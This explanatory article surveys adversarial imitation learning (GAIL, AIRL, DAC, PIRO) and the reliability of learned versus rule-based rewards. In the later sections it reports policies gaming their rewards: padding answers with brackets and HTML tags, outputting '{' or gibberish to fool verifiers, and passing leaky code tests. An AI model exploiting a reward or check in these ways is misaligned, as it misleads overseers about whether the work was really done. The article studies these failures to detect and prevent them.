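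Ho and Ermon's objection still applies to an agent that will only ever imitate one expert in one unchanging environment, because that agent has no use for a learned reward. However, AIRL with an unrestricted reward did about as well as GAIL on four standard imitation tasks, so learning a reward barely reduced performance.

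## Why are the two-stage methods hard to tune and unstable?

A hand-written reward function stays the same throughout training. In GAIL and AIRL, the reward comes from a discriminator that trains alongside the policy, so whenever one network improves, the other faces a different problem. Many researchers describe this family of methods, called *adversarial imitation learning*, as unstable and sensitive to its settings. Several separate faults cause these problems, and most have remedies that keep the learned reward.

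### Two networks that must keep pace

An untrained arm moves so differently from the expert that a fast-learning discriminator soon tells them apart almost perfectly and scores everything the arm does near 0. Under GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), an action with a score of 0.01 gets a reward of about 0.01, and one with a score of 0.001 gets about 0.001. The first action is about ten times as expert-like, but the policy has to learn from a difference in reward of less than 0.01. If the discriminator learns too slowly, its rewards suit an earlier version of the policy. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy, a bottleneck in the discriminator that limits how much updates can change the networks.

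The reward also changes when both networks learn at a sensible speed. Suppose the expert keeps the drawer open three times as often as the agent does. An open drawer then has a score of 0.75 and gives a reward of 1.39 per step. Once the agent matches the expert, the score falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69. At a discount factor of 0.99, the value of holding the drawer open for ever falls from 139 to 69, although the task hasn't changed. The Q-function's old estimates then have to be corrected while the policy relies on them. Freezing the reward would prevent this, but the policy could then exploit the frozen model's mistakes.

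Starting from a good policy does not avoid the problem. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) first trained policies to copy the demonstrations and then switched to adversarial training. The policies usually got worse at once, because the untrained discriminator and value network pushed them in random directions. In most environments, the pretraining helped very little in the end.

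A discriminator can also memorise the demonstrations. GAIL can learn from as few as 200 recorded steps, which is few enough for a neural network to store. The discriminator may then give a low score to any other state, even one that differs from the expert's by a centimetre, so a policy as good as the expert's would receive little reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reduces this risk with a *gradient penalty*, a form of regularisation that discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply between similar inputs.

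Recent theory helps explain why regularisation works. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise large rewards and penalise the policy for drifting. They prove a bound on the gap between agent and expert that shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice attempts and N the number of demonstrations. But the gap in the theorem includes the penalties, at fixed strengths that somebody still has to choose.

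### A reward for staying alive

Some of the trouble comes from the formula that turns the discriminator's score, D, into a reward. GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative. When the discriminator cannot distinguish the agent from the expert, D is 0.5 and the agent receives a reward of 0.69 at every step. Rewards stop when an attempt ends, so surviving 100 more steps adds 69 to the agent's total, before discounting, whatever the agent does in them. Another common formula, log D, is never positive. At D = 0.5 it gives a reward of −0.69 per step, so the same 100 steps reduce the total by 69 and the agent gains by ending the attempt early.

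Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much this can matter on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose attempt ends when it falls. They replaced GAIL's discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for everything. The agent learned to stay upright without using any demonstrations and scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions. A good score for GAIL on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator learned anything about the expert.

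In a task that the agent should finish quickly, the same bias does harm. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two positions and a goal. The expert moves from the first position to the second and then to the goal. A dawdling agent goes back to the first position once before finishing. A perfect discriminator gives the move forward a score of 1/2, the move back 0 and the final move 2/3, so these moves pay 0.69, 0 and 1.10. At a discount factor of 0.99 the returns are:

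| Behaviour | Rewards, step by step | Return | Return if the end also pays 0.69 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.69, 1.10 | 1.78 | 69.7 |
| One loop, then the goal | 0.69, 0, 0.69, 1.10 | 2.44 | 69.0 |

The loop earns more than the expert's own route, much as the badly shaped bicycle reward paid for going in circles.

AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), is positive when the discriminator's output D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. The agent may learn to end its attempts early, avoiding further negative rewards, before it learns anything else.

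The last column of the table shows the repair in Discriminator-Actor-Critic, or DAC. Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an attempt as a state of its own, an *absorbing state* that the agent enters and never leaves. They add this state to the demonstrations and to the agent's experience, and the discriminator learns a reward for it, where earlier methods had implicitly given it 0. The return from the last real step becomes

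$$R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r(s_{\text{absorbing}})$$

If the agent and expert both finish the task, the absorbing state has a score of about 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.69 at every step, forever. Finishing therefore no longer means giving up future reward, and the expert's route gives the most total reward. The same rule also works for a walking robot whose expert never falls. The absorbing state then appears only in the agent's data, so GAIL's formula gives it almost no reward and the robot still has a reason to stay up.

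In code, the fix is one extra input that marks the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues let the Q-function learn the value of that state step by step, because computing it with the formula above was much less stable. They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to reach a block, or push one block against another, as quickly as possible. With 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, GAIL's reward failed completely without the absorbing state, while DAC soon learned to imitate the expert. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out a drawback of the method, that every environment needs a wrapper to add the extra states.

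### A hard problem inside an easier one

Inverse reinforcement learning has to discover good behaviour from nothing in every round, even though copying an expert ought to be easier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that in the worst case the number of interactions grows like the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. With two actions, that is about a million interactions for a 20-step task and a trillion for a 40-step one.

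GAIL avoids solving the whole problem in each round, but according to Kostrikov and colleagues it could still take up to 25 million steps in the environment to learn from those 200 recorded steps. At that rate, trying 25 combinations of settings would take 625 million steps.

DAC cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 10 on average, mainly by training repeatedly on stored experience. It recomputes the reward of each stored step with the latest discriminator. Reusing old experience makes the method less precise, because the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of all the agent's past policies. A correction exists in theory, but it can make the updates very noisy, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that the method worked well without it.

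### Half a million trained agents

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to adversarial imitation, but most publications had tested only one or two at a time. Orsini and colleagues implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents on 10 tasks. Five tasks used simulated walkers and runners. The other five used a robot hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from people and one with demonstrations from a trained agent. Each agent had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept.

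They drew the settings at random, dropped the clearly bad values and drew again. For each choice, they then reported the score a designer could expect after trying about 13 random combinations of the other settings. Varying the other settings matters because the best value of one often depended on another.

The clearest case was the discriminator's learning rate. With no regulariser, the best rate was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy's reinforcement learning algorithm (0.0001 to 0.0003). The same was true with two regularisers that change only the discriminator's loss. With regularisers that act on the network itself, such as a gradient penalty or *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, the learning rate made little difference. Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow learning is itself a form of regularisation.

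An experiment that varies one setting at a time would miss the interaction between the gradient penalty and the learning rate. A researcher who removed the penalty without changing the learning rate would see performance drop and conclude that the penalty is essential. An earlier study that used a single combination of settings reached that conclusion. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results with no explicit regulariser on four of that study's five environments, and did not test the fifth because it was too simple.

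That finding also counts against the complaint about instability. Regularisation helped little or not at all on the four easiest tasks (Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Walker2d and Ant). It helped on the harder ones, but several regularisers did about equally well, including dropout and weight decay, which are standard in neural network training. Orsini and colleagues also used the same values for nearly all settings across all 10 tasks, adjusting only the discriminator's learning rate and the scaling of its inputs, and still got competitive results. Adversarial imitation can therefore be quite reliable once someone has found good settings.

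Some results were less reassuring. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. The source of the demonstrations changed which choices were best:

| Choice | Demonstrations from a trained agent | Demonstrations from people |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
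| Discriminator input | States and actions, on most tasks | States only |
| Discriminator size | Of little importance unless very small | Small networks clearly better |
| Regularisation | Less important | More important |

One likely reason is that the agent could not match the people exactly. The people chose when to stop and sometimes paused to think, while the agent's attempts always lasted 200 steps. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's formula sets no limit on the penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits. GAIL's formula corresponds to a measure of mismatch with a fixed maximum, so it may work better despite unavoidable differences.

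Only two environments had usable human data, which is too few to support a general rule about which formula to use. Still, their results cast doubt on the usual practice of testing imitation methods on demonstrations from trained agents. Most of the evidence for GAIL and AIRL comes from such tests.

Orsini and colleagues also confirmed the effect of the absorbing state. Adding it removed the large advantage that −log(1 − D) had over the other formulas on tasks where attempts vary in length and longer ones are better.

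### Choosing settings without a true reward

All those comparisons used the environment's own reward to score each agent. Someone who needs imitation has no such reward, since otherwise the agent could train on it directly. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) studied how a designer could choose settings without that reward. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments with three methods: *behavioural cloning*, which simply copies the expert's actions; an adversarial method similar to DAC; and PWIL, which has no discriminator and trains on a reward computed from distances to the demonstrations. They then simulated 100 designers per method and environment, each of whom tried 25 combinations of settings and kept the one that scored best on some substitute for the true reward.

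The learned reward did poorly as a substitute, though it seems the obvious choice. A run can have a high total learned reward because its policy is good or because its discriminator is easy to fool, and the scale of the reward differs from run to run. For the adversarial method, simply comparing the agent's actions with the expert's was usually a better guide than the learned reward.

The best substitute for the true reward was a distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations. When the simulated designers used it to choose both the method and its settings, the resulting agents performed about as well as the demonstrator on average. So tuning without a true reward is often possible. But on the robot hand tasks, each method did much worse when the designers chose its settings with this distance instead of the true reward, which suggests that published scores overstate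 what users would get. The distance also requires states that can be compared sensibly. The states here were lists of positions and speeds, and camera images would need further processing.

A designer might instead tune on a similar task that has a reward and reuse the settings. The table shows what happened with settings chosen on Hopper, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert:

| Tested on | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial | PWIL |
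|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Ant | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

With settings chosen on Hopper, the adversarial method had the best score on that task but nearly the worst possible on Ant and Humanoid. It could do both of those tasks, since it scored 1.03 and 1.10 with settings chosen on them. PWIL, which also optimises a policy against a reward, kept most of its performance on Ant and Humanoid with its Hopper settings. This suggests that the fragility comes more from the discriminator than from the use of a reward. However, PWIL's Hopper settings scored only 0.03 on opening a door with the robot hand.

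Settings generally transferred better from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. For example, the adversarial settings chosen on Ant scored 1.09 on Hopper. A designer who has to reuse settings from another task should probably choose a difficult one.

Later papers still discuss this problem. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) describes adversarial methods as typically sensitive to their settings and presents one that worked across a reasonable range of them. The discriminator's update frequency had little effect on final performance but a large effect on how smoothly training went. Both would matter to a designer who has to decide when to stop training without a true score.

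### Starting the agent where the expert has been

Besides training the discriminator, the demonstrations can make the inner problem easier to solve, because they show which states lie on the way to success. Swamy and colleagues start the agent in one of those states and let it practise from there, so it doesn't have to find the way from the start by chance. For example, a robot arm could begin with its gripper behind the drawer handle and learn to pull before it learns to reach. The number of interactions needed in each round of training then grows only with the cube of the task's length, whereas before it could grow exponentially in the worst case.

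The drawback is that the agent practises mainly where the expert has been. If it makes an early mistake in a real attempt, it may reach an unfamiliar situation and do badly from then on. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the number of steps, as it does for behavioural cloning. For a task of 1,000 steps and an average training error of 0.0001, the upper bound on the loss is 100 points, compared with 0.1 for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the same error.

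Swamy and colleagues therefore mix the two kinds of start in a method called FILTER. In their tests, it found strong policies much faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five environments. Starting from an expert state half the time worked best for walking robots, while doing so every time worked better in mazes. This rate is one more setting to choose, though they advise raising it when exploration is hard. The method also requires a simulator that can put the agent into any chosen state, and it is unclear how to do that with a real robot.

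In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and Wu (2024) pursue the same aim by training the policy on a mixture of its own experience and the expert's. They report that this method needs far fewer interactions than standard inverse reinforcement learning. Orsini and colleagues had tried adding expert data to the policy's training and found only very small gains. On Humanoid, even one expert step for every 256 of the agent's own did significant harm, perhaps because a discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations gives those steps too much reward. The benefit of adding expert data may depend on the rest of the algorithm.

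### Searching for a better reward formula

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, left the discriminator alone and looked for a better way to turn its output into a reward. A language model combined and altered existing formulas, and the program trained a policy with each candidate. It kept the formulas whose policies came closest to the expert's behaviour, measured by the same kind of distance that had worked best for Hussenot and colleagues. The search therefore needed no true reward. It tried 200 formulas in three hours on a small version of the game Space Invaders, and the winner was

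$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sigmoid}(x)\,\big[\tanh(x) + 1\big]$$

where $x$ is log D − log(1 − D), AIRL's reward. The main difference from GAIL lies in how the formula treats bad behaviour:

| Expert's visits per visit by the agent | x | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | −2 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.37 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 7.4 | 2 | 2.13 | 0.86 |

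Chirra and colleagues observed that values near −2 were typical of almost random play. GAIL gives such play 18 per cent of the reward it gives for matching the expert, while the discovered formula gives less than 1 per cent. The new formula's reward also never exceeds 1, which they suggest makes training more stable. On Space Invaders, the new formula brought the agent's behaviour 20 per cent closer to the expert's than GAIL did and raised its score by 12.5 per cent. It also did well on games and simulated robots that were not used in the search.

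However, the gain depends on the regulariser. Over three games, the new formula scored higher than GAIL when both used weight decay or a gradient penalty. It also won by a wide margin (0.80 to 0.32) with *spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply the discriminator can respond to its input. GAIL scored higher with no regulariser and with an entropy bonus. The discovered reward is also never negative, so the agent still gains reward by prolonging an attempt, at 0.25 a step when agent and expert match. That suits games in which a good player survives longer. In a task that should end quickly, it could produce the same loops as GAIL unless the designer adds an absorbing state.

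### Limiting how far the reward can move

PIRO, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, deals with the moving reward directly by restricting how much it may change in one update. The aim is to raise $\ell(\theta)$, the average log-probability that the best policy for the reward $r_\theta$ gives to the expert's actions. Computing it for a new reward would mean training a new policy. Chen and colleagues therefore hold the current policy fixed and use the expert's lead over it under the new reward as an approximation, $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$. The approximation is exact at the current reward and gets worse as the reward changes, because a real policy would respond. They prove a limit on the error:

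$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state and action, and $C$ is a constant. If the designer always picks the reward that maximizes the right-hand side, $\ell$ can never fall. Chen and colleagues call this the first formal guarantee of stability for inverse reinforcement learning.

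The guarantee assumes that someone can compute the best policy for each reward exactly, which Swamy and colleagues showed can be exponentially hard. The constant $C$ is also very large, about 2.7 billion with four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. Changing the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the approximation by no more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $200\,\varepsilon$, so the penalty always outweighs the gain. Applying the rule exactly would therefore leave the reward unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical constant makes the updates too small.

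The practical algorithm replaces $C$ with a penalty that rises if the last update changed the reward by more than a target amount and falls if it changed the reward by much less. It also replaces the exact solution with a few rounds of ordinary policy training. The proof does not cover these changes, so the evidence for PIRO is its experimental results. The table gives average scores over five runs, with one demonstration per task except the pen task, which had ten. ML-IRL is an earlier method that also learns an explicit reward. It improves the policy for one round between reward updates and, unlike PIRO, does not limit how far the reward can move.

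| Task | Expert | GAIL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,158 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Turning a pen | 1,063 | −9 | −251 | 254 |
| Seconds per iteration | | 3–14 | 93–166 | 96–178 |

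PIRO scored highest of the imitation methods on eight of the nine tasks in the full comparison, which included IQ-Learn, a method without a separate reward model. Limiting reward changes added fairly little on the walking and running tasks, because ML-IRL had already closed most of the gap to the expert. It seems to have mattered more in the maze, where ML-IRL failed. Each iteration of PIRO takes far longer than one of GAIL's, although Chen and colleagues argue that steadier progress makes up for this.

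Some of PIRO's lead may come from settings that did not suit the adversarial methods. Chen and colleagues kept each method's original settings, apart from the batch size and the length of training. In their tests on Half-Cheetah, GAIL reached 11 per cent of the expert's score. Hussenot and colleagues tested a more modern adversarial method on Half-Cheetah with 11 demonstrations, and it got at least 83 per cent of the way from a random policy to the expert, whichever of the nine environments its settings came from. FILTER had set a record in mazes for methods that use no reward information, but it scored 0.6 in the large maze when Chen and colleagues tested it.

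PIRO has three settings of its own that control the size of the reward updates. Chen and colleagues varied them one at a time and found little effect within moderate ranges. Such a test can miss interactions between settings. Orsini and colleagues had already found that whether the discriminator's learning rate appeared critical depended on the regulariser. Nobody has yet tested PIRO in a search as large as theirs.

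## Which holds up better under optimisation, a hand-written check or a learned reward model?

School maths problems allow a direct comparison, because the reward can come either from a rule that checks the final answer against the known one or from a model that judges the whole response. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained the same language models both ways on GSM8K, a standard collection of such problems. Their judge, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

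| Reward in training | Accuracy, 0.5-billion policy | Accuracy, 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Judge | 20.7% | 1.9% |

Training on the judge's scores made the larger policy far worse than it was at the start. Ackermann and colleagues saw a policy learn to fill its responses with brackets and new HTML tags, which the judge wrongly scored highly.

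The gap would probably be smaller with a stronger judge, and only the smaller policy's results are averaged over several runs. But this judge's task was easier than usual because it had access to the correct answer, which most learned reward models don't have.

### A reward that worked for only one agent

In many two-stage methods, the policy and the reward model improve together, and the published score measures that policy's performance. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the reward itself by learning it from comparisons, freezing it, and training a new policy on it from scratch.

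McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner. A program that knew the true reward made 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, choosing the preferred clip with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. They varied how long the first agent trained while the reward was being learned, up to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

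The longer the first agent trained, the better it ran and the worse the new agents ran. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because of which clips were compared. When the first agent trained for 8 million steps, it ran well for most of that time, so nearly all the comparisons were between two good clips. When it trained for 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. A new agent starts by flailing, and a reward model trained on very few clips of flailing cannot identify which kind is slightly better.

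A second test shows the fault more plainly. An agent in a 20-by-20 grid earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms connected by a narrow gap. The first agents spent most of their time inside, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and wrongly gave some squares there high rewards. Some new agents did better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then averaged five reward models, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons. Every new agent now did at least as well as the first one, probably because five networks rarely overrate the same square.

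The averaging made almost no difference to the first agent's score, so that score did not reveal the problem. Someone who needs only one working policy can keep it and discard the reward. But McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method has learned only a policy, not really a reward function. That weakens one of the best arguments for the two-stage route, that the reward can be used to train other agents later. However, their tasks were simple, and in an even smaller grid, extra training of the first agent did not harm the new agents.

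*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same test to a method that starts from a faulty proxy reward and corrects it with feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to the best possible in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. But in the glucose task, the policy got worse when trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair.

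### When more optimisation starts to hurt

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far language models can be trained against a frozen reward before the reward stops being reliable. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

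They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. This is the quantity that the usual drift penalty limits. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

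$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ mostly sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, it looks like this:

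| Answers sampled | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |

The proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so a designer who watches only that score won't notice that the policy is getting worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then checked that it held up to 60,000.

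With larger proxy reward models and more data, the gold score peaked higher and declined more gently. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

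This decline in the true score means the proxies must have had worse errors than random noise, such as large overestimates of unusual answers. Suppose the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, with the true score and the noise following bell curves of the same spread. Answers that scored 2 points above average on the proxy would then, on average, have a true score 1 point above average. Selecting answers with higher proxy scores would therefore still raise the true score on average, by half as much.

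In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the settings. The gold score also comes from a model, so it may differ from what people would prefer.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, and prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

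$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may spend, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p$ is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling only from 4.2 to 5.2 times $\sigma$. It also raises the useful distance $K$ from 8.7 to 13.3, and moving the policy further than that risks exploiting the proxy without any real gain.

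They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ itself explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact shape. In these experiments, they selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that have no reward model.

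### Checking answers by rule

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* avoids a learned reward where the task allows it. A *verifier*, a program that checks the output, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one or if a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, like the success check for the drawer, but a language model that already solves some of the problems gets a useful signal from the start.

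DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used hand-written checks to train its model DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning tasks. In its 2025 report, the company said it avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken more computation and complicated the process.

Hand-written rules also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on responses to problems from four maths collections. More than 99 per cent of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, and up to 22 per cent on the hardest collection. A rule may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The rules rejected correct answers from stronger models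 more often, because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

Huang and colleagues then had a language model take a second look at every answer that the rule rejected. They trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on each version of the reward and measured its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks at the best point of each run:

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
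| Before training | 41.0% |
| Rule only | 55.0% |
| Rule, then an off-the-shelf model | 57.3% |
| Rule, then a model trained as a verifier | 55.6% |

The second check by an off-the-shelf model added 2.3 points and made training take about a quarter longer. The trained verifier failed during policy training, although its accuracy beforehand suggested it would do better than the off-the-shelf model. Among answers that the rule had rejected, it accepted 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49 per cent before its training, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as an independent judge. After about 450 rounds of policy training, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply. The policy had learned that a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, would often pass.

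The off-the-shelf model could also be fooled. When Huang and colleagues attacked a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer, it accepted 23.6 per cent of those made of empty symbols, and the trained verifier accepted 29.5 per cent. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the off-the-shelf model's flaw.

One learned verifier, xVerify-3B, did hold up. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and the main kinds of attack succeeded against it about 1 per cent of the time or less. When a policy was trained against it, the verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This suggests that designers should test a verifier with attacks as well as measure its accuracy before choosing it, since the verifier that collapsed was the more accurate of the two that Huang and colleagues first compared.

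### Tests that accept wrong programs

A rule that checks maths answers mostly errs by rejecting correct ones, which gives the policy little to exploit. Tests for code can accept a wrong program if none of them covers the inputs on which it fails. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites Rajan's audit of two public collections used to train coding models. For 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests accepted at least one wrong solution.

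Zhang measured how such gaps affect training, using 250 short programming tasks. Each task came with about three tests, and another project had generated about a hundred more. One group of policies trained on the original tests and the other on the extra ones, with five runs of 400 steps in each group and everything else the same. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. About 48 per cent of the rewarded answers that failed the extra tests were verified as wrong code. Yet on new tasks, the policies trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, and a gap larger than 0.75 points was ruled out with 95 per cent confidence. Wrong code also accounted for 45 and 63 per cent of the undeserved rewards in two other small models.

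The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training, even in a follow-up that lasted twice as long. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors rather than taught the models to look for gaps in the tests. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so a more capable model might behave differently.

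The effect of errors depends on their kind as well as their rate. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which training still worked with random mistakes in up to 15 per cent of verdicts, because the mistakes averaged out. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, consistently accepting particular wrong answers had effects ranging from slower progress to the collapse of training. The gaps in Zhang's tests were also systematic. They had little effect, but this does not show that such gaps are generally harmless.

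Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a rising reward hides a falling success rate. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers it accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong, so that the policy is right with probability $p(1-q)$. If acceptance rises from 60 to 70 per cent while the wrong share rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the reward improves by 10 points, but correct answers fall from 54 to 49 per cent. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

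$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is what the policy loses as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is what it gains from being accepted more often.

They also prove that the training record cannot be used to determine which case applies, because the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would all look the same if every accepted answer were correct. No monitoring program can therefore detect the wrong answers from that record alone, however long it runs. The proof assumes that the monitor has no independent information about what makes an answer correct. GPT-4o had such information in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which is how it detected the exploit.

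Moya and colleagues propose checking a sample of the answers the verifier accepts and using the results to correct each update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward, it makes wrong accepted answers less likely and correct ones more likely. In their test with a language model, correctness fell while the verifier's reward rose, and the correction reversed this.

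### When nobody can write the check

A robot's work in a real kitchen can't be checked against an answer key, so either a person has to watch and score each attempt, which takes a lot of work, or a model has to score the video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score a video of an attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success), given the instruction. They then used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks the reward model had not seen, including opening a drawer. Each policy started from the same pretrained policy, which rarely succeeded. The table shows each policy's success rate over 20 attempts after training.

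| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

On the drawer task, the person and RoboReward differ by only two attempts out of 20. The gap on the other task is larger, but still uncertain with so few trials. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, did much worse as a source of reward.

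In simulation, where a program can check success exactly, Lee and colleagues compared that exact check with rewards that a model learned from videos. On three tasks, a learned progress score trained policies nearly as well as the exact check. A learned verdict of success or failure did clearly worse. The progress score probably helps because a small misjudgement changes it by one point, while a wrong verdict rewards a failure as a full success. They did not try a hand-written reward on the real arm.

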